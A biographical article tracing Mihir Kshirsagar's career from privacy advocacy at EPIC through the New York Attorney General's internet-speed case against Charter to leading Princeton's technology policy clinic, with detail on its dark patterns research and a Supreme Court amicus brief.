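# Mihir Kshirsagar: career from the New York Attorney General's office to Princeton's technology policy clinic

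## Education and career before the Attorney General's office

Mihir Kshirsagar is an American lawyer who leads the technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), a program in which students and researchers work on current policy questions. He joined it in April 2019 from the New York Attorney General's office, where he litigated consumer protection cases about technology, including the state's lawsuit over the internet speeds that the cable company Charter advertised. Earlier, he worked for a privacy group in Washington and two corporate law firms in New York.

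Most of the outline below comes from one source, Kshirsagar's CITP staff biography, *Mihir Kshirsagar*. A listing with the same title from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado, repeats that biography almost word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm the details. The exact date he started at Princeton comes from CITP's announcement of the clinic.

| When | What |
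|---|---|
| Before 2000, years unknown | Deep Springs College |
| 2000 | A.B., Harvard College |
| By February 2003 | Policy analyst, Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| 2006 | Law degree, University of Pennsylvania |
| After law school, years and order unknown | Cravath, Swaine & Moore; Cahill Gordon & Reindel |
| Until 2019 | Assistant attorney general, Bureau of Internet and Technology, New York |
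| From April 1, 2019 | Lead of the technology policy clinic, CITP |

Kshirsagar started college at Deep Springs, a two-year school on a working cattle ranch in the high desert of eastern California. It has around thirty students at most and charges no tuition. L. L. Nunn, who had made his money in electric power, founded it in 1917 on the idea that education should include manual labor and self-government alongside coursework. Students work on the ranch and sit on the committees that choose new students and hire teachers. The college took only men until 2018, so Kshirsagar's class was all male. Most students go on to finish a bachelor's degree at a larger university, as Kshirsagar did at Harvard.

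### The Electronic Privacy Information Center

Before law school, he worked at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research center that opened in Washington in 1994 to work on privacy and civil liberties. According to CITP, he was a policy analyst who educated policy makers about what new surveillance technologies meant for civil liberties. Four items published from February to about May 2003 give more specific detail about his work, and all four concern airline security.

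Much of what Kshirsagar did at EPIC is explained by its method, which was to request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, sue if the agency stalled, and base its arguments on the records it obtained. In 2002, for example, Washington's police were building a camera network. The Nation reported in *DC's Virtual Panopticon* that the network began with thirteen cameras and was planned to grow to 1,000. EPIC obtained logs of police flights over political demonstrations, and its executive director, Marc Rotenberg, took them to the city council. Rotenberg (2002) argued in *Testimony of Marc Rotenberg* that the logs showed the danger to protesters was more than theoretical. He did not mention Kshirsagar, and it is unknown whether Kshirsagar had a part in that campaign.

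The airline work followed the same pattern. On February 24, 2003, Kshirsagar and EPIC's deputy counsel, Chris Hoofnagle, signed *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2003), a public comment, or written response to an agency's request for views, on a planned federal database of airline passengers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had announced the database that January. The database would hold every traveler's flight, reservation and payment details until the trip ended. If TSA judged someone a "possible risk", it would keep the record for 50 years and could add financial data and material from intelligence agencies. TSA also proposed not to tell people whether the system held a file on them, although the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records about individuals, generally gives people a right to see and correct such files.

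Kshirsagar and Hoofnagle could not tell what the database was for, and they built their argument around that. It might be the foundation of CAPPS II, a planned system that would draw on government and commercial data to score each passenger's risk. They had circumstantial evidence for this: TSA was placing the CAPPS II contractor and the new database in the same office. If the guess was right, they had two technical objections:

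- Software that detects credit card fraud learns from a very large number of known frauds, and it was unclear what examples TSA could use to train a system to find terrorists. Law enforcement also has much less room for error than a bank does.
- The commercial data going into the scores was poor. They cited a consumer group's finding that more than 70 percent of credit reports contained errors.

The database might instead be a watch list of named suspects, in which case, they argued, TSA had no clear reason to collect information on everybody else. They saw a constitutional problem either way, since the Supreme Court had recognized a right to associate anonymously in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) and a record of people's movements would weaken that right. The filing closes with four questions to TSA, including how it would decide that a person was a risk and how that person could challenge the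 decision.

The argument about error seems the strongest part of the filing, though the two signatories don't estimate the number of false alarms. Americans were then making more than 600 million airline trips a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Plan to Screen Passengers Defended*, so a system that wrongly flagged one trip in a thousand would produce more than 600,000 false alarms annually. In the rest of the filing, the signatories mostly demand facts, because TSA had released so few. The signatures don't show which passages Kshirsagar drafted.

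He also spoke for EPIC in the press. Two days after the filing, TSA's head, James Loy, told reporters that CAPPS II would respect individual privacy. Kshirsagar told the Los Angeles Times that such a system risked "making an airport into an all-purpose police stop". He had some grounds for this, since the government's own notice allowed the data to be shared with many law enforcement and intelligence agencies. TSA officials replied that they would compile no dossiers and that the system would work more like a store's credit card check, signaling whether a passenger needed a closer look.

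EPIC's *watchlist foia analysis* recounts that EPIC sued TSA in December 2002 for records about the watch lists already in use. By April 2003, the agency had released heavily redacted documents, including complaints from travelers whom the lists had flagged by mistake. Ryan Singel covered the release for Wired News, in a story that Farber (2003) reposted as *EPIC TSA FOIA in Wired*. Singel described Asif Iqbal, a management consultant from Rochester who needed FBI clearance twice a week to fly to work. Iqbal shared a name with a man whom the United States had been holding at Guantánamo Bay for over a year. Kshirsagar told Singel that he was preparing slides about "due process problems", and that "those three words don't capture what these people went through". Around May, Jones's *What's Your 'Risk Score'?*, an article for the magazine In These Times, quoted him calling the government's handling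 of the list "clearly shoddy".

Singel described Kshirsagar as an attorney for EPIC. This appears to be a mistake, because Kshirsagar had signed the February filing as a policy analyst and was still three years from earning his law degree. EPIC's lead lawyer in the watch-list suit was David Sobel.

CAPPS II never went into service. *Insecure Flight*, a later paper on the watch lists, reports that Delta Air Lines refused to hand over passenger data for a trial after a public outcry, and that TSA eventually abandoned the plan and replaced it with Secure Flight. EPIC was one of several opponents. Jones also names the American Civil Liberties Union, the former Republican congressman Bob Barr and Senator Ron Wyden, so no one can sensibly say how much a single policy analyst contributed to the outcome.

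### Law school and the two firms

Kshirsagar received his law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 2006. If he studied full-time for the usual three years, he probably left EPIC in the summer of 2003, shortly after those interviews.

Kshirsagar's next period, in private practice, is the least documented. CITP lists two New York firms, Cravath, Swaine & Moore and then Cahill Gordon & Reindel, and describes his work there as antitrust, securities and commercial disputes in "emerging and traditional industries". It names no case or client, and gives no dates for either firm or for his arrival at the Attorney General's office. He may not have joined the firms in the order listed, and the total time he spent in private practice is uncertain.

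The kind of work Kshirsagar did at the two firms is clearer than the details. Securities cases usually depend on whether a company or its bankers misled investors, and commercial cases are mostly contract disputes between businesses. Both firms act largely for big companies. In its Benchmark Litigation directory entry, *Cravath Swaine Moore*, Cravath lists share issuers, financial institutions and audit firms among the defendants it has represented in securities cases. Cahill Gordon & Reindel, founded in 1919, describes its clients as leading financial firms and other multinationals. Kshirsagar therefore probably went from defending companies to bringing cases against them when he joined the state. Some of the skills carry over, because consumer fraud cases also depend largely on whether a company's statements misled the people who paid it money.

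### State attorneys general and how they enforce the law

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. New York voters elect one every four years. The office defends the state and its agencies in court and brings its own cases on the public's behalf against companies that break the law.

If a phone company adds an undisclosed $4 fee to two million monthly bills, it collects $8 million a month, and each customer loses $48 a year. Three kinds of case might follow.

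Section 349 of New York's General Business Law, the state's main statute against deceptive business practices, allows a customer to bring a private lawsuit, but almost nobody hires a lawyer over $48. Customers could in principle bring a class action, but many consumer contracts require individual arbitration instead, and the Supreme Court has largely upheld such clauses since 2011.

A prosecutor, in New York usually a county's district attorney, could bring a criminal case. The prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, normally including a guilty state of mind, and a conviction could send someone to prison.

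The attorney general could bring a **civil enforcement action**. The state generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and under New York's main consumer statutes it need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Nobody goes to prison, but the court can order the company to stop, impose penalties, and require restitution, the return of money to customers who lost it. The attorney general never signed the phone contract, so the arbitration clause does not bind the state, and one case can cover all two million customers.

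These cases can be very large. In August 2026 the social media company Meta settled a case about addiction to its products with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories. According to *Ten Things States Should Do with the Meta Settlement Money* (Meyer and Nguyen, 2026), the states will receive at least $1.2 billion a year for ten years, and the total could reach $16.7 billion. Meyer and Nguyen are former federal enforcers with experience in a state attorney general's office, which they call thinly resourced, and they first recommend that the states hire technologists as staff. Settlement money need not go straight back to individuals. In this case, the states can spend it on any lawful "remedial or restitutive purposes" within their attorneys general's authority.

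Kshirsagar practiced antitrust law at the firms and worked on consumer protection for the state. **Antitrust law** protects competition between companies, while **consumer protection law** covers how a company treats its customers, especially whether it tells them the truth. The phone fee is a consumer protection matter, and printing it in bold on every bill would end the deception. But if the phone company had agreed with its main rival that both would charge $4, that would be price fixing, which violates antitrust law even if the bills are honest.

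His unit there, the Bureau of Internet and Technology (formerly the Internet Bureau), enforces consumer protection, privacy and data security law online. In 2013 the New York Attorney General's Office listed spyware, spam, child safety, privacy and consumer fraud among the unit's subjects in *Internet Bureau*. Besides bringing lawsuits, the staff took complaints from the public, mediated disputes between consumers and online companies, drafted legislation and published reports on new technology.

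He next went to CITP, a research center run jointly by Princeton's engineering school and its school of public and international affairs. CITP has no enforcement powers, so its members can influence policy only by informing or persuading policymakers.

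## The New York Attorney General's case over Charter's internet speeds

At the Attorney General's office, Kshirsagar worked on *People v. Charter Communications*, in which New York accused its largest home internet provider of selling speeds it knew it could not deliver. Charter settled in December 2018 for $174.2 million, and Princeton features the settlement most prominently when it describes his work at the office. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the state's allegations were true.

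### The investigation and the complaint

The state began investigating Time Warner Cable around October 2015. In May 2016, Time Warner Cable merged into a subsidiary of Charter, another cable company, and Charter took on its liabilities and began renaming the service Spectrum. The service then had about 2.5 million household internet customers in New York, who paid well over $1 billion a year. The Attorney General's office had received thousands of complaints about speed and reliability since 2015. It also hired the Columbia law professor Tim Wu as a consultant, according to Next TV's *Suit Targets Charter Over Slow Broadband Speeds*. On February 1, 2017, Attorney General Eric Schneiderman sued in state court in Manhattan, as Fortune's *New York Sues Charter Over Internet Speeds* (2017) reported.

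Most of the detail here comes from two judges' later summaries of the complaint. Sherwood, the state trial judge, summarized it in *People v Charter Communications, Inc* (2018). Colleen McMahon, a federal judge, did so in an April 2017 decision that 35 attorneys general attached to their June 2017 filing, *Comments of the Attorneys General*. The state alleged that since January 2012 the company had promised speeds it knew it could not deliver, and reliable access to services such as Netflix that it knew it could not or would not provide. The state attributed the alleged shortfalls to four failures.

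The simplest cause of slow speeds was old modems. A modem connects a home to the cable network, so a slow one limits the speed of the home's connection. In early 2013, tests by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet service, showed the company that its older modems could not reliably reach even 20 megabits per second (Mbps). The state alleged that the problem affected 900,000 subscribers, some of them on plans advertised at up to 300 Mbps. It also alleged that the company told the FCC it would replace all of these modems and then didn't. Relying on that promise, the FCC left the old modems' results out of its public reports.

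The network itself was congested. Homes in a neighborhood share the capacity of one cable line, so each gets less when many are online. A provider can fix this by splitting the homes into smaller groups or adding channels. The state alleged that the company knew how much congestion would keep customers from getting their promised speeds, and let congestion exceed that level to save money. In Sheth, McGee and colleagues (2017), *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Remand*, a brief that also bears Kshirsagar's name, the state's lawyers wrote that executives had repeatedly rejected their engineers' pleas to fix such problems.

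Wireless connections were even slower. The company had advertised the same speeds over Wi-Fi anywhere in the home, but many of the routers it leased could not exceed 100 Mbps. Distance and interference reduced speeds further. According to the state, typical wireless speeds were 15 to 58 percent of the advertised speed.

The fourth failure was outside the neighborhood network, at the ports, which are the physical sockets where two networks join. Netflix's video enters a cable company's network through them. The state alleged that the company let these ports fill up and then charged Netflix and other content providers for more capacity. According to an internal email, delaying the upgrades "may be artificially throttling" demand. Meanwhile, the company promised "no buffering" in its advertisements.

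The state used at least three tests as evidence on speed: the FCC's, one that the company ran to monitor its own lines, and one that it recommended to subscribers. This was sensible because the company could hardly dismiss tests that it used or recommended. On the 100, 200 and 300 Mbps plans, median speeds were between 28 and 55 percent of advertised speeds. International Business Times reported an average of 85 Mbps on the 300 Mbps plan, which matches the bottom of that range.

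Charter replied that the FCC rated its service highly and that it would fight the suit, according to WNYC's *New York's Biggest Internet Provider Accused of Bilking Customers*. The two sides were partly measuring different things. If half the subscribers to a 100 Mbps plan get 140 Mbps and the other half get 60, the average is 100, but half the customers never get the speed they paid for. The state also accused Charter of padding its averages in the FCC's tests with results from times when few people were online.

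### What the three statutes forbid

The state sued under three provisions of New York law:

- Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows the attorney general to sue a business over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality.
- Section 349 of the General Business Law forbids deceptive acts and practices in business.
- Section 350 of the same law forbids false advertising.

The attorney general can use section 63(12) to enforce the other two. Under all three, the state had to show that the company did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that mattered. Courts judge an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, so even a literally true sentence can break the law.

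The state asked for an order stopping the practices, restitution to subscribers, penalties, and disgorgement (giving up the money gained from the violation). It didn't have to prove intent, but it made the company's knowledge central to the complaint and quoted internal documents as evidence of that knowledge.

### The detour through federal court

Charter first took the case to federal court, on February 24, 2017. It relied on **preemption**, the rule that federal law displaces state law where the two conflict or where Congress intends it to. Preemption is ordinarily a defense that a state court can hear. To move the case, Charter needed a much rarer version, complete preemption, in which Congress has replaced a state claim with an exclusively federal one. McMahon noted that the Supreme Court had found complete preemption in only three statutes, which covered union contracts, employee benefits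 and interest charged by national banks.

Charter argued that the Federal Communications Act was among these statutes because it allows customers to sue telecommunications companies over unreasonable practices. Sheth, Kshirsagar and the other state lawyers answered that the act has a savings clause, which expressly preserves existing state remedies.

On April 27, McMahon sent the case back to state court. She relied on the savings clause and on the FCC's repeated statements that states could police deceptive practices. She also reasoned that, because Congress had allowed the FCC to waive the federal right to sue altogether, it would make little sense for Congress to have abolished every state remedy as well, since the agency could then remove the only remedy left.

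McMahon declined to make Charter pay the state's costs. The state's lawyers had argued that Charter had no plausible basis for moving the case, but she found the move wrong but not unreasonable. She also wrote that Charter "may well have a viable defense" if it could show that New York's laws conflicted with federal law, and left that question to the state court.

Meanwhile, in May 2017, two industry trade associations, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the FCC to declare that providers following its disclosure rules need not disclose anything more, and that advertising "up to" a maximum speed was consistent with federal law. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general, including Schneiderman and Ken Paxton of Texas, opposed the petition as an attempt to escape state enforcement.

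### Charter's defenses in the state courts

In Manhattan, Charter asked Judge O. Peter Sherwood to dismiss the complaint. When deciding such a motion, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Sherwood denied the motion on February 13, 2018. A five-judge panel of the Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously upheld his decision on June 21 in *Matter of People v Charter Communications, Inc* (2018). Neither court decided whether Charter had deceived anyone.

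Charter's most serious argument, the one McMahon had left open, was that New York was now calling a federally approved measure deceptive. The FCC's Transparency Rule required providers to disclose accurate information about their service. A provider could satisfy the speed requirement by publishing its average speeds on weeknights between 7 and 11 p.m., when use is heaviest. Charter said it had done this, and that its measured averages regularly met or beat its advertised speeds.

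Sherwood answered that the federal protection covered only the official disclosure. The FCC had warned that a provider could not excuse an inaccurate advertisement by pointing to an accurate disclosure elsewhere. The claims about modems, Wi-Fi and reliability were unrelated to the official disclosures, and at various times the FCC's program had not fully measured the 100, 200 and 300 Mbps plans.

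This seems right, but Sherwood also called the FCC's purposes irrelevant because Congress had expressly preserved state law. That reasoning is doubtful, since the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a savings clause does not stop a federal regulation from overriding state law that conflicts with it. The Appellate Division didn't repeat the point. It held more simply that the Transparency Rule does not displace state laws against fraud, deception and false advertising.

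In a related argument about Netflix, Charter said that the FCC had authority over disputes between networks and that New York was treating an ordinary business negotiation as fraud. Sherwood replied that the state was accusing the company of promising subscribers smooth access while deliberately letting that access get worse, and was not trying to regulate the deals.

Charter next argued that reasonable people understand the "up to" in its advertised speeds as a maximum. Sherwood relied on two New York precedents. In *Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002), the state's highest court had allowed a suit over internet service advertised as "up to 126x faster" than a dial-up modem, because the customers alleged that it rarely, if ever, came close to that speed and that the causes were largely within the provider's control. The other case concerned credit cards advertised with limits of "up to" $2,500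 when the real limits were often below $400. The court held that consumers would take the advertised number as representative of what they were likely to get.

Charter also had a precedent in *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, in which federal courts had dismissed a suit over an "up to" claim, reasoning that the phrase leads consumers to expect that speeds may be lower. Sherwood distinguished the case because the customers in *Fink* had complained only about certain applications, such as Skype, whereas New York said the whole service was slow. The distinction is fair, but the reasoning in *Fink* about the phrase wasn't limited to particular applications, and Charter could have kept pressing it. The Appellate Division allowed the claim to proceed because the parties still disagreed about whether the company had delivered the advertised speeds consistently.

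Charter also called some of its language **puffery**, the legal term for boasts too vague for anyone to take as factual promises, such as "blazing fast." But "no buffering" can be tested, and Charter conceded that buffering and lag can be measured in milliseconds. Sherwood held that a company can't protect factual claims by mixing boasts in with them. The appeals judges were more cautious about individual advertisements. They did not have the full text of each one, so they left open the possibility that some were only puffery.

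Finally, Charter asked for the case to be paused while the FCC considered the industry's petition. Sherwood refused, because judges routinely decide whether advertising is misleading and don't need engineering expertise to do so. Charter also pointed to the FCC's January 2018 order repealing most of its net neutrality rules, which had limited how providers could treat internet traffic. That argument also failed, because the FCC had written in the order that states would keep their role in protecting consumers from fraud.

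### The settlement

Schneiderman's successor, Barbara Underwood, announced the settlement on December 18, 2018. Hudson Valley Post's *Spectrum to Refund Customers $62.5M for Defrauding Subscribers* sets out the terms. The settlement totaled $174.2 million, including $62.5 million in cash. Charter would pay $75 each to more than 700,000 current subscribers, and another $75 to roughly 150,000 of them who had an inadequate modem for at least two years.

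The average payment was therefore about $89, with around 550,000 people getting $75 and the rest getting $150. By these counts, the payments total $63.75 million, slightly more than the announced figure, presumably because the subscriber counts are rounded.

The other $111.7 million was free television. About 2.2 million internet subscribers were eligible, or $51 each. Those who also had cable could choose three months of HBO or six months of Showtime, unless they already had both. Everyone else got a month of Showtime and a month of Charter's streaming service. HBO's own streaming service then cost about $15 a month, or $45 for three months, and the state seems to have valued the benefit at roughly retail prices. The benefit probably cost Charter less, and it was worth little to anyone who didn't want the channels. The $62.5 million is a better guide to what customers recovered. It was less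 than 7 percent of one year's internet revenue from New York, though the case covered five years.

In *N.Y., Charter Spectrum Settle 2017 Internet Speed Lawsuit; Some Customers Getting Refunds*, Dampier (2018), who writes for a consumer advocacy site, reports that former customers got nothing from the settlement. Dampier also says that cash went only to customers on the faster plans in areas Time Warner Cable had upgraded, which did not include Buffalo and Rochester. According to Hudson Valley Post, however, having an inadequate modem or router was enough to qualify.

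Dampier reports that the settlement did not require Charter to admit wrongdoing. The company said it was pleased to settle a dispute over "certain Time Warner Cable advertising practices in New York prior to our merger", although the state had accused it of continuing those practices after the merger.

Charter did agree to change its conduct, and most of the changes match an allegation in the complaint:

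- It had to describe its advertised speeds as "wired" and disclose that wireless speeds vary.
- It had to support its speed claims with an accepted testing method and drop any plan that failed.
- It could not promise "no buffering" or a particular Wi-Fi speed without proof.
- It had to supply new customers with equipment capable of the speed they were buying, and offer free replacements to existing customers whose equipment was inadequate.
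- It could call speeds "consistent" only if they met an FCC measure of consistency.

The last of these goes back to the problem with averages. The FCC's measure is the percentage of the advertised speed that a set share of customers receive for a set share of the time, so a provider can't pass by giving half its customers more than the advertised speed and the other half less.

Other internet providers in New York soon accepted much the same advertising terms as Charter in settlements, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. This may have mattered more in the long run than the refunds, because Charter's competitors could no longer gain an advantage by making looser claims.

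### Kshirsagar's part in the case

Six lawyers appear on both the complaint and the 2017 brief. The three senior lawyers were Manisha Sheth, who ran the office's economic justice division; Kathleen McGee, chief of the Bureau of Internet and Technology; and Simon Brandler, a senior adviser. The other three, Aaron Chase, Kshirsagar and Kate Matuschak, were assistant attorneys general. The complaint also lists a project attorney, Alexander Goldman.

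Princeton Engineering's *Tech policy clinic builds 'virtuous loop' of real-world research and learning* gives Kshirsagar a more prominent role, calling him "lead trial counsel" for a 2018 settlement with an internet provider, which must be the Charter settlement. His Silicon Flatirons biography also calls him lead trial counsel, but for his work at the bureau in general.

The two accounts are compatible because a lead trial lawyer, who runs a case from day to day and would present it in court, often has supervisors whose names go above his on the filings. The state's papers list the three assistants alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate rank. McMahon's decision, however, lists Kshirsagar first, ahead of Chase, which is modest evidence that he was leading. Another lawyer, Ester Murdukhayeva, represented the state in the 2018 appeal. Since Charter settled, Kshirsagar never had to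 present the case at trial.

Kshirsagar later described the work as taking complicated technologies apart to "show how they actually make a difference on the ground". That fits the Charter complaint, in which the state had to explain modems, shared cable lines and network ports to a judge and connect each to a promise in an advertisement.

Descriptions of the result also differ. Princeton Engineering calls it the largest consumer payout by an internet provider in US history, a claim that started with the Attorney General's office. According to Next TV's *Charter to Fork Over $174.2M in New York AG Settlement*, the office believed the $62.5 million in refunds was a record, and Underwood stated it as fact. The Silicon Flatirons biography says Kshirsagar obtained "one of the largest consumer payouts in the State's history", which compares the settlement with payouts by companies of every kind.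 This is harder to check because the biography doesn't name the other cases or make clear whether the payout means the cash or the full $174.2 million. The claim about internet providers is narrower and has a clearer source, so it is safer to repeat.

The same biography refers to "matters" in the plural, but no other known case from his years at the bureau has his name on it. The date he joined is also unknown. The earliest document that places him there is the Charter complaint of February 2017, so it is unclear whether he worked on the investigation from its start. He left for Princeton a few months after the settlement.

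## How Princeton's technology policy clinic began and how it works

Kshirsagar was the clinic's first leader, but CITP had already planned it and secured funding under its director at the time, the computer scientist Ed Felten. Princeton announced the gift on November 8, 2018, in *Gift expands impact of Center for Information Technology Policy* (2018). An anonymous donor funded a wider program on technology and democracy, which included the clinic and, as Princeton Engineering also reported, policy fellowships for doctoral students in technical subjects. CITP's advertisement for "an experienced policy professional" to lead the clinic called the money an alumni gift, so the donor was presumably a Princeton graduate. Neither the announcement nor the job advertisement included the amount. Kshirsagar started less than five months after the announcement.

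CITP modeled the clinic on those at law schools, where students learn by working on real clients' cases under a supervising lawyer. Princeton has no law school, and the clinic's students and researchers are mostly computer scientists, engineers and social scientists. They offer policymakers research instead of representing clients in court. Princeton called the clinic the first of its kind, but law schools such as Berkeley's already ran technology clinics, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to clinics that train technologists.

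The original plan also included working with startups and writing simple guides for citizens and small businesses, but CITP's later list of the clinic's activities includes neither. Kshirsagar gave a talk on how he set the clinic's priorities, *Launching CITP's Tech Policy Clinic* (2020), and the abstract mentions flexibility and "the ability to be realistic" as parts of effective policy work.

### What the clinic does

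In a **case study**, an outside organization brings a problem from its own work, and CITP's researchers help it think the problem through. One of the first came from Toby Negrin, chief product officer of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. More than 250,000 people edit Wikipedia each month, and they debate its rules in largely unstructured online discussions. Negrin worried that "loud voices," the most persistent editors, could dominate these discussions without representing everyone else. Men from North America and Western Europe also make up a disproportionate share of editors.

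Negrin had learned about All Our Ideas, an online survey tool that the sociologist Matthew Salganik helped create. He approached Kshirsagar and Salganik, who was CITP's director by the time Princeton described the project. Ashley Gorham, a political theorist at CITP, then led a year-long study of how editors argue about the rules and which tools might bring more people in. Negrin hoped to find solutions that Wikimedia could discuss with its editors and eventually build into its software. Princeton Engineering, writing while the research was under way, reported no such software changes. Negrin's team did a second case study on how to value Wikipedia content that appears elsewhere, such as in Google's search results.

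Robin Berjon, head of data governance at The New York Times, brought the different problem of how the company could benefit from effective advertising and still protect its readers' privacy. Kshirsagar said that the aim was not necessarily to change a specific policy, and that the impact was "harder to measure" because the clinic was helping people examine how they do their work. That's plausible, and Negrin did call the outside perspective "incredibly helpful", but it is also hard to tell when a case study has failed if no specific change is required.

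The clinic's **policy roundtables** bring researchers and officials together to discuss one subject in detail. Officials can speak more freely because the roundtables follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The best-documented roundtable, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in late 2019, led to a paper. The pandemic then interrupted the series.

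Kshirsagar teaches a seminar for computer science undergraduates in which two or three students each research part of the same question and then combine their results. In the first seminar, in fall 2019, Jordan Heinzel-Nelson studied police use of facial recognition. She reviewed academic work on racial bias in the technology, and she and a classmate interviewed police about how they used it. Kshirsagar later advised her senior thesis on using satellite images to evaluate farming and food programs in developing countries. He also planned a fall 2021 seminar for graduate students in public affairs.

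Student research outside the seminars has sometimes reached the public quickly. While Montana was trying to ban TikTok from collecting data, Yash Parikh, a computer science student, found that a Missouri government website about Covid vaccines was sending visitors' data to TikTok. He and Kshirsagar published the finding on CITP's blog and suggested the state might not have known about the data sharing.

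The summer fellowship places undergraduates in government agencies to work on problems the agencies supply. It began in 2020 with nine fellows from Princeton and other universities. Kshirsagar and Tithi Chattopadhyay, CITP's associate director, taught them law, policy and computer science in a three-day online course. The fellows then worked for the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or the New York City mayor's technology office. Michelle Ly, a Stanford student, helped the consumer bureau streamline how it collects the data it uses to decide whether a company has broken the law. Chattopadhyay said that interest in such careers was growing but the path into them was "not very clear".

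Finally, the clinic writes **public comments** and **amicus briefs**, which come from people who are not parties to a case. Its early subjects were similar to those of Kshirsagar's old bureau. CITP lists comments from August 2019 to June 2020 on data security at financial companies, children's online privacy, California's privacy law and paid endorsements.

### From dark patterns research to the FTC

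Dark patterns are interface designs that steer or deceive people into choices they would not otherwise make. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur, Jonathan Mayer and colleagues used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found about 1,800 examples. Some were countdown timers that pressed customers to buy before a deal ended. More than 40 percent of the timers restarted when they ran out or had no effect on the offer.

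Princeton researchers took the subject to the FTC, which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The clinic held its day-long roundtable with FTC officials, and that discussion helped shape *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, a paper by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021). Mathur was a postdoctoral researcher at CITP, and Mayer taught computer science and public affairs.

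The three began by reviewing how their own field defined a dark pattern, and found 19 conflicting definitions across 20 academic papers and four government reports, bills and laws. Some researchers, for example, defined dark patterns as deceptive but then listed designs that deceive nobody, such as an app that nags its users by asking for the same permission every day.

They concluded that dark patterns have no single common feature, but that designers use two broad methods. Designers can change people's choices, for instance by removing an option or making it harder to reach, or change the information people have, for instance by hiding a fee until the last screen. This doesn't explain why the designs are wrong, so the three set out four possible reasons.

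They applied each to a form from the gym chain Virgin Active. To refuse marketing, customers had to untick one box and leave the next one ticked.

| Reason for objecting | What the design does wrong | How to test the form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual welfare | Costs users money, privacy or effort | Give some people a clearer form and compare how well each group's choices match its preferences | People's preferences are hard to measure, and all marketing tries to shape them |
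| Collective welfare | Harms society or the market, for example by weakening competition or trust | Measure trust in the market before and after people use each form | Someone has to weigh one group's losses against another's gains |
| Regulatory objectives | Undermines the purpose of a law | Where the law requires informed consent, ask people what each box does | The law's purpose needs its own justification |
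| Individual autonomy | Interferes with people's own decisions | Ask whether people notice that they have a choice | It also condemns designs that leave people better off |

The reasons can support different conclusions. A player may be happy to let a game message all her friends for a bonus. She thinks she loses nothing, but her friends get spam.

The two welfare tests need a baseline, a neutral design for comparison. All four tests need a threshold for how bad a result must be before the design counts as a dark pattern. The three discuss a threshold from the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, who count a design as a dark pattern if it more than doubles the share of people who accept an offer. Suppose 10 people in 100 accept on a neutral page and 25 accept with the suspect design. The design accounts for 15 of the 25, so it is more likely than not the cause of any one acceptance,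 which meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case.

But under this threshold, a design that raises acceptance from 1 percent to 3 percent would count as a dark pattern, while one that raises it from 50 percent to 90 percent would not, even though the second sways twenty times as many people. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer did not endorse this threshold. They wrote that any threshold needs its own moral justification, and that a threshold could instead be a simple difference or an absolute number.

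Critics had dismissed dark patterns as the hard selling that shops have always done. The three cited earlier researchers' reply that online companies can do it cheaply, at enormous scale, and with automated testing to find the version that works best. They proposed measuring how much those differences matter.

They sketched all of these studies but did not run them, and they did not choose among the four reasons. The paper gave regulators no rule to apply, but it did offer a way to turn the complaint that a design is sneaky into a testable claim. A confusing checkbox has no equivalent of the advertised speed that served as the baseline in the Charter case.

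The FTC held a public workshop, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, on April 29, 2021. Mathur was on one of the panels, according to the FTC's agenda, and Strahilevitz was due to present his research with Luguri.

It is uncertain how much the clinic influenced the FTC. Its researchers had raised dark patterns with officials more than a year before the workshop, and one of the researchers was on the program. Specialists have since credited the 2021 paper with supporting regulatory and legal action on dark patterns. However, the FTC had other reasons for its interest. Senators had introduced a bill against dark patterns in 2019, California voters had approved a law in 2020 that covered them, and European authorities had published reports. The FTC also described the designs as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy, decision-making, or choice", which is almost the wording of the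 Senate bill. It might well have held the workshop without Princeton, and outsiders can't trace any later decision to the roundtable because it was closed.

### The Supreme Court brief

The clinic filed its first Supreme Court amicus brief on December 6, 2022, in *Gonzalez v. Google*. CITP lists Kshirsagar and Nia Brazzell, a researcher in its Emerging Scholars program, as the brief's authors, but misdates it to December 2023, after the court had ruled. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Varun Rao also contributed.

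The case concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress passed it partly because a state court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory post. The court reasoned that moderating its bulletin boards made Prodigy more like a publisher than a bookstore, and the ruling gave websites a reason not to moderate at all.

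ISIS terrorists killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, in the Paris attacks of 2015. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, arguing that YouTube had aided ISIS by recommending ISIS videos to potential recruits. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 blocked most of the claims. It reasoned that YouTube's recommendation system was a more sophisticated version of a search engine, because both select content based on what the user has entered or done.

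In *CITP Tech Clinic Files Amicus Brief In Gonzalez v. Google Case*, Brazzell and Kshirsagar (2022) wrote that the brief explained how recommendation systems work and how different readings of the law would affect platforms' accountability. Platforms had far more control over what people saw in 2022 than in 1996 because they now assembled a personal feed for each user. Brazzell and Kshirsagar warned that if the court accepted the Ninth Circuit's idea of a neutral algorithm, a platform might escape liability even for distributing content in a discriminatory way or improperly demoting other people's posts.

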